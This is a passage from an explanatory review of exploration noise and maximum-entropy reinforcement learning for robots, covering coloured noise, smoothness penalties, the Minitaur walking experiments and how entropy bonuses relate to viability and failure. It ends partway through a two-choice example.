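Researchers later looked for simpler ways to make noise smooth. *Coloured noise* is random noise whose power at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^β, so the choice of β sets the balance of slow and fast fluctuations. *White noise* (β = 0) is the usual fresh draw at every step. In *pink noise* (β = 1), doubling the frequency halves the power. *Red noise* (β = 2) is smoother still. An algorithm can generate a long sequence of noise in advance and add it to the commands one value at a time.

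Unlike gSDE, coloured noise makes each action depend on earlier noise as well as the state. Raffin and colleagues objected to smoothed noise for this reason, since the standard theory assumes the policy needs only the state. In practice, SAC can learn from actions chosen in almost any way, so it can use coloured noise without changing its objective.

Eberhard, Hollenstein and colleagues found in *Pink Noise Is All You Need* (2023) that pink noise beat both white and Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise on a wide range of tasks, and recommended it as the default. For PPO, *Colored Noise in PPO* (2024) found that a colour between white and pink worked best. Pink noise's advantage over white may be less consistent than the averages suggest. López, Ernst and colleagues tested several colours on 12 simulated tasks in *Infant Spontaneous Movement Noise Improves Exploration in Deep RL* (2026). Pink noise had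 a higher average score than white, but it did not win significantly more than half of the paired runs. Only noise that became gradually smoother during training won significantly more than half, and its share was just 56%.

López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to... Red?*, recommended red noise for robot arms after 6,000 training runs on four simulated tasks with an arm and a robotic hand. They calculated *jerk* from how abruptly the change between successive commands varied. Red noise reduced jerk during training to 32% of its level with white noise, compared with 53% for pink noise and 44% for gSDE. Learning was also more efficient on average with red noise than with white noise, but most of the gain came from the easiest task, moving the gripper to a target. When the arm had to grasp a block, many kinds of coloured noise slowed learning, possibly because they held the gripper open or closed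 for too long.

gSDE learned least efficiently of all, but López and Cruz redrew its weights only once per episode. Raffin and colleagues had already found that such long intervals can limit exploration, so the comparison does not settle how red noise compares with gSDE at n = 8. López and Cruz also measured jerk in the commands, not in the movement of a physical arm.

### Smoother noise travels further

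Smooth noise explores better because it moves the robot further, but this also brings the robot closer to obstacles. If the wheeled robot described earlier faces a wall half a metre away, its chance of hitting the wall within a second is below 0.1% with fresh noise at every step and 31% with one random velocity held for the whole second.

The simulated arm shows the same effect. When López and Cruz drove it with noise alone for 50 steps, the gripper's maximum distance from its starting point averaged 24.5 cm with white noise and 61.4 cm with red noise. They warn that strongly correlated noise can push an arm to the limits of its workspace. In a simpler test by López and colleagues, points moving at random in a square stayed near the centre under white noise but tended to get stuck at the edges under red noise.

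The main danger for a walking robot is losing balance. A sideways push that reverses after 0.02 seconds hardly tilts the body, while the same push held for a third of a second may tip it over. With gSDE, the random weights may push the robot in the direction it is already leaning, and the push then grows as it leans further.

Koryakovskiy and colleagues found such a conflict when they compared exploration methods for Leo. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise gave the highest return but also the most falls. PADA, a method that makes each action depend on the previous one, greatly reduced gearbox fatigue, but Leo still fell often. Choosing an exploration method only by gear wear could therefore lead to more falls.

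### Penalties on jerky actions

Another line of work makes the policy itself smoother. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) introduced CAPS, which adds two penalties to the policy's training loss. The first grows with the difference between the actions for successive states, and the second with the difference between the actions for similar states. On a real quadrotor drone, smoother control cut power consumption by almost 80%. Raffin and colleagues point out that CAPS does not smooth the exploration noise, so Mysore and colleagues could train only in simulation.

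Engineers can also put the penalty in the reward. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) subtracts the size of the change between successive actions, and also penalizes large actions and changes in joint velocity. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) instead gives a positive reward that shrinks as the change between actions grows. Random changes in the command then lower the reward, so training can push the policy toward less noise and therefore less exploration.

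Too much smoothing can prevent a robot from doing its task. In *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026), a strong CAPS penalty produced very smooth motion but reduced the success rate on a manipulation task to 73.3%. *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reduces this conflict by penalising only changes between successive states and increasing the penalty steadily from zero during training, so the policy learns what earns reward before it learns to do it smoothly. On five simulated tasks, this reduced a measure of rapid command changes by 63% on average without lowering the average return on any of them.

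Ahn and colleagues then transferred policies from simulation to a real Franka arm, which had to hold its gripper within 10 cm of a target for one second. Ordinary PPO succeeded on 8% of 36 targets, CAPS on 50% and the new method on 72%. With a tolerance of 5 cm, the new method succeeded on 17%.

They aimed for a smooth final policy rather than smooth behaviour throughout training. The penalty is weakest at the start of training, which is when Leo's gears failed fastest. Early jerks do no damage in a simulator, but a robot that learned this way on its own hardware would still need smoother noise to protect its motors.

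## A four-legged robot that learned to walk by maximum-entropy learning

Ordinary SAC draws fresh noise for every motor command, the kind of exploration that damaged the tendons of David's neck. Yet Minitaur, a small four-legged robot, learned to walk with SAC on its own hardware in about two hours. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) believed this was the first time that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, had taught a real four-legged robot to walk without practice in simulation. Earlier robots had improved their gaits on hardware, but they didn't start from scratch. For example, Ha, Xu and colleagues write in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* that a 2004 system by Kohl and Stone needed a reasonable starting policy because unstable gaits would have broken the robot.

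### How soft actor-critic learns from little data

SAC combines a store of past experience called a *replay buffer*, two networks that estimate the value of actions, a network that chooses actions, and an automatically adjusted temperature. After each step, the algorithm saves the state, action, reward and next state in the buffer. Training then draws random batches from the buffer, so one step on the robot can contribute to many updates. Old steps remain useful because they record what an action did in a state, whichever version of the policy chose it. PPO, by contrast, needs new experience for nearly every update. Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, estimate that methods that reuse old data need about a tenth as much data as methods that don't. Needing less data usually also means fewer falls while the robot learns to walk.

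The networks that judge actions are the *critics*. Each one estimates Q(s,a), the soft value of taking action a in state s. For every stored step, the algorithm calculates a target

y = r + γ [ min( Q₁(s′,a′), Q₂(s′,a′) ) − α ln π(a′|s′) ]

and moves both critics towards it. Here s′ is the stored next state and a′ is a new draw from the current policy. The last term is the entropy bonus, since −ln π averages out to the policy's entropy. Slowly changing copies of the critics supply the Q values in the target, which keeps the target from jumping about as the critics learn.

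With only one critic, the policy would tend to favour commands whose Q the critic overestimates. Suppose ten commands all have a true Q of 5, and the critic's estimates are off by up to 1 in either direction. The policy will favour the command with the highest estimate, and the robot will try it, even though it is no better than the others. Taking the lower of two estimates helps because the estimate used is then too high only if both critics overestimate the same command. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, a fuller account of the algorithm, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) found that SAC could learn even a difficult simulated humanoid task with one critic, but that it learned much faster with two.

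The *actor* is the policy itself, a network that outputs a centre and a spread for each command. During training, the algorithm draws a random number ε and sets the action to centre + spread × ε. The critics are smooth functions of the action, so differentiating them shows which small change of command would raise Q, and the actor can improve without trying every neighbouring command on the robot. It maximises the lower Q estimate minus α ln π, which rewards it for keeping some spread wherever several commands are about equally good.

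### A temperature that adjusts itself

The first version of SAC used a fixed temperature α, and its performance depended heavily on the value chosen. On standard simulated tasks, it worked well when Haarnoja and colleagues multiplied the rewards by 1 to 10, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature. A simulated Minitaur needed a multiplier roughly a hundred times larger. Finding the right value on a real robot would take several training runs, and the robot would fall during each one. The best temperature also changes during training, because the policy collects more reward as it improves.

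Engineers instead choose a target for the average entropy, and the algorithm adjusts the temperature after each update:

α ← α − λ ( average entropy − target )

The constant λ sets how fast α changes. α falls when the policy is more random than the target, which gives reward more weight, and rises when the policy is less random. Haarnoja and colleagues set the target at −1 for each dimension of the action, or −8 for the Minitaur's eight-dimensional action. If a command can range from −1 to 1, a policy that chooses evenly from 18% of that range has an entropy of −1. A wide range of targets worked about equally well on all the simulated tasks, including the Minitaur.

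The target applies to the average over states, so the policy can be nearly deterministic when the robot is about to tip over and more random when it stands firmly. But the policy can distinguish these states only after the critics have learned which ones are precarious. The target also stays the same throughout training, so a robot that already walks well must still act randomly in some states.

The scale of the rewards matters only because of the entropy bonus, so automatic adjustment removes a difficulty that the bonus created. The adjustment is still an advantage over earlier maximum-entropy methods, and it may have made the hardware experiment practical.

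### Two hours of practice

The Minitaur weighs about 7 kg. Each leg has two motors and can swing only forwards and backwards. The motors drive the legs directly, so there are no gears for jerky commands to wear down. The policy received the angles of the eight motors, the body's sideways and forward tilt, and the speed of both tilts. Hardware delays meant that these 12 readings did not fully describe the robot's situation, and learning suffered badly. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore added the previous five sets of readings and commands, which brought the policy's input to 112 numbers.

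The reward for each step was

r = Δx − 0.05 |ä| − 0.5 |roll| − fold

where Δx is the distance moved forward, measured by cameras around the room, and ä is the acceleration of the joints. Roll is the sideways tilt, and the last term penalises front legs that fold too far under the body. The researchers added the penalties for roll and folding because these were the most common ways for the robot to fail. So although the robot learned without a model, its engineers had already put some of what they knew about its falls into the reward.

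Training took 160,000 steps, in about 400 attempts of up to 500 steps (10 seconds) each. At 50 steps a second, the robot was moving for 53 minutes of the two hours. The rest of the time went on other things, such as putting the robot back in position. Attempts averaged 400 steps, so if the rounded figures are right, at least 80 ended early, most likely in falls.

With the finished policy, the robot walked at 0.32 m/s. Its gait was regular, with about two leg swings a second, although nothing in the system required this. The manufacturer's trotting controller has a similar rhythm at that speed, but the learned gait had a much wider stance and kept the body lower.

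### What protected the robot, and what entropy added

Most of the protection during training came from measures unrelated to entropy. The researchers set the motors to follow commands softly, so the legs gave way under load. They smoothed the commands for the first 50 attempts, when the policy was most erratic, and used a reward that discouraged abrupt movements throughout. The policy chose a target position for each leg within fixed bounds instead of setting motor forces directly. A person had to step in whenever the robot fell or ran out of floor space, which Ha and colleagues say happened hundreds of times in a single training run. Hardware and communication errors were also frequent, and the researchers ran data collection, camera tracking and training as separate programs so that they could restart one without losing the others.

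Haarnoja and colleagues do not report how often the robot fell or was repaired, so the damage from those two hours is unknown. They warned that falls would quickly damage the hardware, and said the lack of a safety layer was an obstacle to training larger robots such as ANYmal.

The evidence for what entropy contributed comes from simulation. On four standard tasks, SAC with automatic temperature did as well as or better than PPO, DDPG, TD3 and a carefully tuned SAC with fixed temperature. DDPG and TD3 also reuse stored experience, but their policies are deterministic and explore through added noise. Like SAC, TD3 has two critics, which makes it the closest of these algorithms to SAC without the entropy bonus. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the bonus, because the algorithms differ in other ways.

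On the simulated Minitaur, SAC again learned from the least data and needed fewer attempts. Other policies often got stuck "diving forward", a lunge that gains some distance and ends in a fall. SAC kept its action entropy higher, stopped diving sooner and moved on to better gaits. This is the best evidence in the experiment that entropy reduced falls during learning. The researchers trained only SAC on the real robot, so no similar comparison exists for it.

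### Does training with noise make a robot steadier?

Haarnoja and colleagues argue that entropy also makes the finished policy more robust. Random commands during training repeatedly push the robot slightly off course, so it visits many states that a less random policy would never reach, and it learns to recover from them. A later push is more likely to leave it in a state it has learned to handle.

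The robot had trained only on flat ground, but it walked up and down a slope, pushed through a pile of wooden blocks and stepped down stairs. The researchers repeated these tests ten times, and the robot succeeded every time. It also recovered from all ten pushes to its back or side. In simulation, the SAC policy withstood sideways pushes of up to 220 newtons for half a second, while the best policy from 1,000 PPO training runs withstood up to 130 newtons.

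These results are good, but they don't show that entropy caused them. PPO policies also act randomly during training, so noise alone can't explain the difference in simulation. On the real robot, the wide, low stance might by itself explain the steadiness. Noise may have led the robot to adopt that stance, but testing this would require training a second policy on the same robot with a much lower entropy target. The researchers wrote that they "suspect" entropy was responsible for the simulated result, but they state this as fact when they discuss the terrain tests.

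### Fewer interventions

Ha and colleagues used the same type of robot and also trained it with SAC, but aimed to do so without human intervention. Their system learned separate policies for walking forwards and backwards, and before each attempt it chose the one that would take the robot towards the middle of the training area. In simulation, this cut the number of times the robot left the area to 5–10% of the figure for training on a single task. After each fall, a hand-written controller took more than 12 seconds to stand the robot up. To protect the motors, the researchers also filtered out rapid changes in the commands.

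To reduce the falls themselves, they added a safety constraint to SAC. Its signal is

f = min( 15° − |pitch|, 30° − |roll| )

where pitch is the forward or backward tilt. A robot with 20° of pitch and 10° of roll has f = −5°. The average of f must not be negative, and the algorithm enforces this with a weight that adjusts itself in much the same way as the temperature. It therefore adjusts two weights at once, one to keep the commands random enough and the other to keep the body level enough.

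In simulation, the robot fell about 40 times while learning with the constraint and over 100 times without it. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to even fewer falls, but finding that weight takes many trial runs.

On flat ground, the real robot learned both gaits in an hour and a half. Two of the three training runs needed no manual resets, and the third needed two when the robot got stuck in a corner. The robot could stand up by itself, so a run without manual resets could still include falls. Learning took 5.5 hours on a memory-foam mattress and 4.5 hours on a doormat full of crevices. These surfaces required 20 to 30 manual resets, largely because the training areas were smaller.

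### Fewer minutes of data

By 2022, the same approach worked on a more capable robot, including outdoors. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained a Unitree A1, which has three motors per leg, to walk within 20 minutes. It learned indoors and on grass, mulch and a hiking trail, using only its own sensors. Their algorithm extended SAC, but they attribute the speed to careful engineering, particularly to making up to 20 times as many critic updates for each step on the robot. Normalising the signals inside the critics kept the extra training from making their estimates unreliable.

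Smith and colleagues also limited how far the robot's joints could move from the starting pose, to 0.2 radians (11°) at one joint of each leg and 0.4 radians at the other two. They found this limit crucial for learning. In early tests on the real robot, bending the legs further in the starting pose led to fewer failures. A separately learned policy stood the robot back up.

Levy, Westenbroek and Fridovich-Keil (2024) reduced the practice time much further in *Learning to Walk from Three Minutes of Real-World Data*. Their Unitree Go1 reached 0.98 m/s on hard ground and 0.53 m/s on memory foam. It fell often at first, but its policy became robust after about a minute and a half of data.

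| Experiment | Robot | Steps | Time in motion | Falls and interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haarnoja and colleagues | Minitaur | 160,000 | 53 min | Hundreds of interventions |
| Ha and colleagues, flat ground | Minitaur | 60,000 per gait | 20 min per gait | 0, 0 and 2 manual resets |
| Smith and colleagues | A1 | 20,000 | 17 min | Learned policy for getting up |
| Levy and colleagues | Go1 | 18,000 | 3 min | Frequent falls for the first 1.5 min |

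The times in the table are the number of steps divided by the number of commands per second. They leave out resets and pauses for computation, so the Go1's three minutes are not comparable with the Minitaur's two hours. Levy and colleagues used almost as many steps as Smith and colleagues, but their robot completed them faster because its policy sent 100 commands a second instead of 20.

The Go1 also had more help, because Levy and colleagues gave the algorithm the robot's mass and geometry and a hand-designed gait for the policy to modify. To model the robot's motion, the algorithm had to learn only the forces that the known physics left out, mainly those from contact with the ground. It then used this model to generate extra training data for SAC.

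Levy and colleagues had the Go1 take the mean action of its policy rather than random actions, because adding noise to its commands made its behaviour unacceptably erratic. The randomness stayed inside the model. They criticise restricting the commands until noise is tolerable, because that severely limits what the finished policy can do. SAC still trained the Go1's policy, but the entropy bonus no longer made the robot behave randomly.

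### Most robots now learn in simulation

According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), nearly all current research on walking robots trains policies in simulation and then transfers them to the robot. The paper calls training directly on two-legged robots prohibitively expensive and unsafe, because learning a stable gait typically takes tens of millions of steps, or months of continuous operation. The quadrupeds in the table needed far fewer steps, but they are also harder to knock over and closer to the ground when they fall.

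Simulation has also removed much of the advantage in speed. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a four-legged robot crossed varied real terrain, including a test site that imitates the surface of the Moon, using a policy trained in simulation for less than 20 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The A1's physical training took about as long, but here all the falls during training were simulated.

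SAC's ability to learn from little data matters less when thousands of simulated robots can practise at once. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) found that standard SAC performed poorly in this setting, partly because its initial exploration was badly calibrated when the commands had no fixed bounds. The paper's modified version of SAC still adjusts the temperature automatically, and this adjustment improved both stability and final performance.

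Learning on hardware is still useful where simulators are inaccurate or a robot changes over time. Ibarz and colleagues report that wear and other hardware changes can make a learned gait stop working within a few weeks. *Simulation Distillation* (2026) trains a model of a quadruped in simulation so that the model can adapt quickly with real data. In *Robot Trains Robot*, a humanoid hanging from cables learned to swing itself from scratch on hardware, because the motion of the cables was hard to simulate. A robot arm helped by amplifying or damping the swing, and the first stage of training collected 50,000 real-world steps.

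## How entropy can keep a policy away from failure

The Minitaur walked steadily over slopes and blocks, but that experiment could not separate the effect of the entropy bonus from the effect of practice with noisy commands. The two effects are easier to tell apart on a simple grid. The Q-learning section of Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* (2018) describes a grid with a cliff along its bottom edge. The agent starts in one bottom corner and has to reach the other, one square at a time. Each step has a reward of −1, but stepping off the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff.

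Two classical algorithms learn different routes on this grid, although both explore by making a random move with probability ε = 0.1. After each move, Q-learning shifts its estimate of that move's value towards

r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

which is what the move would be worth if the agent always chose the best-looking action from then on. SARSA replaces the maximum with the Q of the action the agent actually takes next, random or not. Q-learning therefore learns to walk along the edge, and its random moves sometimes carry it over. SARSA's estimates for the squares beside the cliff include those falls, so it learns a longer route further up the grid and collects more reward during training.

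When ε is 10%, each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of losing 100, because one random move in four points at the cliff. That is an average loss of 2.5 per step, while walking one row higher adds only two steps to the whole trip, so the longer route is better on average. But if the cliff is ten squares long, the edge becomes the better route once ε drops below about 0.8%. SARSA stays away from the edge only while its own moves are random, and Sutton and Barto note that both algorithms end up on the edge if ε gradually shrinks.

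SAC and Q-learning both learn from actions that an older policy chose, but SAC also has an entropy bonus. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues show that the best policy under this maximum-entropy objective stays away from the cliff, even when the agent stops acting randomly and follows the most likely route. This works only if the temperature stays high enough, so when robustness matters, they advise against the common practice of gradually lowering it during training.

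### Counting viable actions

The viability kernel is the set of states from which a robot can still avoid failure. Viable actions keep the robot inside this set, and some states offer more viable actions than others. Heim and colleagues illustrate this with a spaceship that hovers at one of four heights and has three actions: strong thrust, weak thrust and no thrust. Gravity is stronger near the ground. At the second-lowest height, only one of the three actions avoids an eventual crash. At the lowest height, the ship has not crashed yet, but no action can prevent a crash.

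The ship at the second-lowest height is viable even though it can never climb back up. Viability is therefore a weaker requirement than Moldovan and Abbeel's, which would forbid the ship from descending that far because it could not return home.

Computing the viability kernel is usually impractical for a real robot. Heim and Badri-Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, explain that the general method divides the state space into a grid, which quickly becomes too large. Faster methods for particular kinds of system can generally handle 6 to 10 dimensions, but the Minitaur's policy took 112 numbers as input. An entropy bonus is appealing here largely because it doesn't require computing the kernel.

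The link between entropy and viability is a simple inequality. If a policy takes only viable actions, and state s has n(s) of them, then

H(π(·|s)) ≤ ln n(s)

because entropy is highest when the policy chooses evenly among its options. Massiani and colleagues first put a fence along the cliff, which removes the moves that lead over it. An agent beside the cliff then has three moves instead of four, so its entropy is at most ln 3 = 1.10 instead of ln 4 = 1.39. An agent that maximises future entropy loses up to 0.29 for every step it spends there.

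The effect spreads beyond the squares beside the cliff. Consider an agent one row further up, on a wide grid with no rewards and no discounting. With two moves left, a step towards the cliff leaves three safe moves to choose from, and a step in any other direction leaves four. That makes 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 15 safe sequences of moves. The policy with the most total entropy makes all 15 equally likely, so it steps towards the cliff 3 times in 15, or 20% of the time. Looking further ahead strengthens the bias:

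| Moves left | Towards the cliff | Left or right, each | Away from the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 17% | 27% | 30% |

With four moves remaining, an agent beside the cliff steps away 44% of the time. The policy still visits the edge occasionally, because avoiding it completely would leave fewer options in the row above and lower the entropy there too.

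Heim and colleagues proposed the number of viable actions in a state as a measure of safety, but Massiani and colleagues point out a flaw in adding up that number along a path. A state can have many viable actions, most of which lead to a state with only one viable action left. The count includes all of them, even if the policy has to avoid most of them to keep more than one viable action available. The policy's entropy depends only on the actions it takes, so a policy that gains entropy from those actions also has to go to the states they lead to.

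### What a higher temperature changes

These experiments use a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner, the cliff occupies the three squares to its right, and the whole right-hand column is the target. Each step outside the target gives a reward of −1. Once the agent reaches the target, it no longer moves, but it can still choose among four actions and keeps receiving the entropy bonus.

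Massiani and colleagues computed the best policy at temperatures of 1, 4 and 8. As the temperature rose, the most likely route moved further from the cliff and took longer to reach the target. When they removed the reward, an agent starting on the right still headed for the target, where it could use all four actions forever. From the left, its most likely route led to the top-left corner. With a discount factor of 0.95, the entropy available at the distant target didn't make up for the entropy the agent would lose sooner near the cliff.

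They also prove that a higher temperature never lowers the total entropy of the best safe policy. Suppose policy A is best at temperature α and policy B is best at a higher temperature β. If G is the expected return of a policy and S its total discounted entropy, then

G_A + αS_A ≥ G_B + αS_B

G_B + βS_B ≥ G_A + βS_A

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (β − α)(S_B − S_A) ≥ 0, so B has at least as much entropy as A. The first line then shows that B's return is no higher than A's.

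Massiani and colleagues define the policy with more entropy as "S-robust", but they do not prove that it withstands disturbances better. They argue that it should, because it tends to visit states where a random error is less likely to result in an unviable action. They support this argument with experiments and leave a precise version to future work.

### Penalties in place of a fence

Confining a learning robot to the viability kernel would require knowing the kernel, so engineers usually penalize failure instead. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that in ordinary reinforcement learning, without an entropy bonus, some finite penalty is always large enough to make the best policy avoid failure from every viable state while earning as much return as any safe policy could. Larger penalties also work in theory, but in practice a very large one can hamper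 exploration or make the calculations unstable.

With an entropy bonus, no finite penalty makes the random policy perfectly safe, because action probabilities proportional to exp(Q/α) never reach zero. Suppose a state has four actions that are equally good except that one carries a penalty p. The probability of taking that action is

1 / ( 1 + 3e^(p/α) )

| Penalty p | α = 1 | α = 4 | α = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
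| 10 | 0.002% | 2.7% | 8.7% |
| 15 | under 0.001% | 0.8% | 4.9% |
| 100 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

For any fixed penalty, raising the temperature pushes this probability towards 25%, the same as for any other action. Keeping it at 0.1% requires a penalty 5.8 times the temperature. So a higher temperature moves the typical route away from danger, but also makes the agent more likely to take a dangerous action when one is within reach.

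Massiani and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call a policy *δ-safe* if it never gives an unviable action a probability above δ in a viable state. For any δ above zero, a large enough penalty makes the best policy δ-safe and brings it as close as desired to the best policy with a fence. The penalty in their proof grows linearly with the temperature.

A small δ does not protect a robot much by itself. At 50 commands a second, a robot that stays in a state with a 0.1% chance of an unviable action will take one after about 20 seconds on average. A more useful result is that the policy's mode, its most likely action, is completely safe once the penalty exceeds some finite threshold, even though sampling actions from the policy carries some risk at any finite penalty. With four actions, the most likely one has a probability of at least 25%, so it must be viable if the penalty keeps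 every unviable action below 25%.

The threshold depends on both the temperature and what happens after a failure. In the version of the grid without a fence, an agent that falls off the cliff stays there, receives no more −1 rewards and keeps collecting the full entropy bonus. Apart from the penalty, falling is as good for the agent as reaching the target, and the cliff is often closer, so a small penalty would not keep the agent away from it.

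The penalty usually arrives at the moment of failure, but failure may have become unavoidable some time earlier, and discounting shrinks the penalty in between. If a robot hits the ground half a second, or 25 steps, after the decision that caused the fall, a discount factor of 0.99 reduces the penalty at that decision to 78% of its size, and a factor of 0.95 reduces it to 28%. The required penalty therefore grows exponentially with this delay. Applying the penalty earlier would help, but this takes some knowledge of which states make failure unavoidable.

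### A pendulum and a hopper

The grid is small enough for a computer to find the best policy exactly. Massiani and colleagues also trained SAC on two simulated machines to test whether the effect still appears when a neural network learns from experience. They trained 25 policies at each of several fixed temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0, instead of letting SAC adjust the temperature.

The pendulum is a rod that starts upright, with a motor at its pivot. The reward is highest at a lean of 40°, but the motor is too weak to hold the rod there, so trying to reach the target leads to a fall. Leaning 90° or more counts as failure, which ends the attempt with a penalty of 90. All the policies leaned towards the target without falling. At higher temperatures they held the rod closer to upright, which earned less reward but left the motor with more strength in reserve and more viable commands.

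The hopper is a one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and for staying in a healthy posture. Leaving that posture ends the attempt and brings a penalty. The penalty is 500 in the paper's text but 300 in its list of settings.

The researchers took the mode of each policy and added a random disturbance to every command, drawn evenly from the range −ε to ε. Here ε is the size of the noise, not the probability of a random move. Commands range from −2 to 2 for the pendulum and from −1 to 1 for each of the hopper's three joints. The researchers ran each policy 100 times at each noise level. The table shows the average share of runs without a failure.

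| Temperature | Pendulum, ε = 1 | Pendulum, ε = 2 | Hopper, no noise | Hopper, ε = 0.4 | Hopper, ε = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 93% | 44% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 28% | 96% | 82% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 42% | 100% | 70% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 100% | 63% | 100% | 97% | 58% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 61% | 89% | 85% | 60% |

On the pendulum, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.4 turned a policy that usually failed under moderate noise into one that almost never did. Raising it above 0.8 brought little further gain.

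The hopper results show the same trend but vary much more. Policies trained at a temperature of 0.5 did worse under noise than those trained at 0.4, and at 1.0 the hopper failed in 11% of attempts even without a disturbance. Training runs at the same temperature also differed widely. At a temperature of 0.8 and ε = 0.8, the average was 58% with a standard deviation of 43 percentage points, so some policies nearly always stayed up and others nearly always failed.

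The hopper also lost more performance in exchange for robustness. Its gait slowed as the temperature rose, and at high temperatures some policies stood still and collected the reward for a healthy posture. The test counts standing still as success because the robot never fails, so part of the improvement in the table may come from robots that stopped doing the task. If the only way to do a task passes through states with few viable actions, the same preference for options can make a policy fail, as the next section describes.

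It is also unclear how much of the robustness comes from keeping options open. The researchers added no outside noise during training, but SAC acts randomly while it learns, and a higher temperature makes its commands more random. High-temperature policies therefore had more practice at recovering from errors, which is how Haarnoja and colleagues suggested explaining the Minitaur's robustness. The pendulum gives the best evidence that viable actions are a separate cause, because its policies had it stand where more commands were safe. Varying the temperature while keeping the training data the same would help separate the two effects.

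### Protecting return is not the same as preventing failure

*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021), an earlier paper, does prove a kind of robustness, but for return. It considers an adversary that changes how the world responds to actions, within some limit, after the policy has finished learning, and proves that maximum-entropy learning can guarantee a minimum return against the worst such change. This limit is at least T times the policy's average entropy per step, where T is the number of steps in an attempt, so a more random policy has a guarantee against larger changes.

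The guarantee applies only if the policy trained on a modified, more pessimistic reward:

r̄ = (1/T) ln r + H(next state | state, action)

The logarithm makes low rewards count for much more. Reducing r from 1 to 0.01 lowers ln r from 0 to −4.6. The second term is the entropy of what happens next. It is hard to calculate without a good model of the robot, but it drops out if the dynamics are equally random everywhere. The original reward must be positive, so an engineer cannot penalize failure with a negative reward.

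A policy can earn a high return and still fail sometimes. Suppose a robot divides its attempts evenly among ten routes, and someone then puts an obstacle on one of them. The robot still earns about 90% of its earlier return, but it hits the obstacle in one attempt out of ten. Massiani and colleagues want the robot to avoid failure in every attempt, and they describe this aim as complementary to keeping the return high.

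Eysenbach and Levine's experiments show the benefit of having several routes. In one task, a simulated robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and the researchers searched for the worst place to move the hole to. When the hole moved 1.5 or 2 cm, only the maximum-entropy policy still succeeded. With larger shifts, both it and the standard policy failed. In another task, an agent had to pass between penalized regions before reaching open ground. The maximum-entropy policy acted with little randomness near the penalized regions and more in the open. Adding the same noise everywhere to a standard policy helped it get round a new obstacle but also made it enter the penalized regions.

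The two papers also differ on whether the policy should stay random after training. Eysenbach and Levine keep it random, because it takes different routes only by acting randomly and their guarantee on return grows with its entropy. Massiani and colleagues use the policy's mode, which follows a single route at a safe distance. Switching to the mode gives up the return guarantee, but a policy that stays random has some chance of taking an unviable action.

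Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an entropy bonus can never exactly equal the effect of preparing for the worst change in dynamics. If every reward is zero, for example, changing the dynamics cannot affect the return, but the entropy bonus remains. This limits how far Eysenbach and Levine's theorem can be extended but does not contradict it, because the theorem gives only a lower bound.

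Ashlag and colleagues also show that entropy bonuses can make the worst outcomes arbitrarily worse for a risk-averse agent. They add that action entropy usually spreads randomness along one main path, so it may not help when a large obstacle blocks that path. Eysenbach and Levine found that their policies took other routes in such a case, but stress that robustness appears only at relatively high temperatures.

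### The finished policy and the training period

The proofs about viability assume a finite number of states and actions and no chance events. A legged robot satisfies none of these assumptions. On slippery ground, it may have a small chance of falling whatever it does. No state is then strictly viable, because no policy is certain to avoid failure. The robot's joint commands are also continuous, so the argument that the most likely of four actions has a probability of at least 25% does not directly apply. The pendulum and hopper have continuous states and actions, which suggests that the effect extends beyond the proofs' assumptions, but neither is a physical machine.

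These results all describe policies after training. For the grid, the researchers calculated the best policy from known rules, so no agent had to fall off the cliff. SAC learned the pendulum and hopper tasks without such rules, so a penalty could teach it to avoid failure only after it had failed or come close enough for its critics to generalise. Training took 250,000 steps for the pendulum and a million for the hopper, compared with 160,000 for the Minitaur. Massiani and colleagues do not report how many failures occurred during training. A high temperature may have increased the number, since it made the commands more random before the critics had learned which ones were dangerous.

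Viable actions can also protect a robot while it learns, through a different mechanism. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to minimise failures during training with a filter that replaces each unviable action with the nearest viable one. An action counts as viable if the robot can then avoid failure with high probability over a limited number of steps. The filter requires the boundary between viable and unviable actions in each state, and classical methods for finding it need detailed knowledge of the machine and scale poorly to robots with many joints.

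## How entropy can lead a policy into failure

The pendulum and hopper policies stayed safe by keeping to states where many commands were acceptable. In some tasks, the agent can't avoid states where few commands are acceptable. A car that has begun to slide wide on a bend, for example, may get back on course only with one combination of steering and braking, while most other commands take it off the road. Zhang and colleagues show that in tasks like this, the entropy bonus can turn a policy away from the only actions that would succeed. They attribute the failure to the maximum-entropy objective itself, not to poor exploration or lack of data. The failing policy scores highest under that objective, so longer training only brings the agent closer to it.

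### A problem with two choices

In the simplest example, an agent chooses two numbers between −1 and 1, one after the other. A negative first number leads to a good state, where a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1 and any other number earns −20. A first number of zero or more leads to a bad state, where every second number earns −1. PPO learned the best plan, which is to choose a negative number and then one close to zero.

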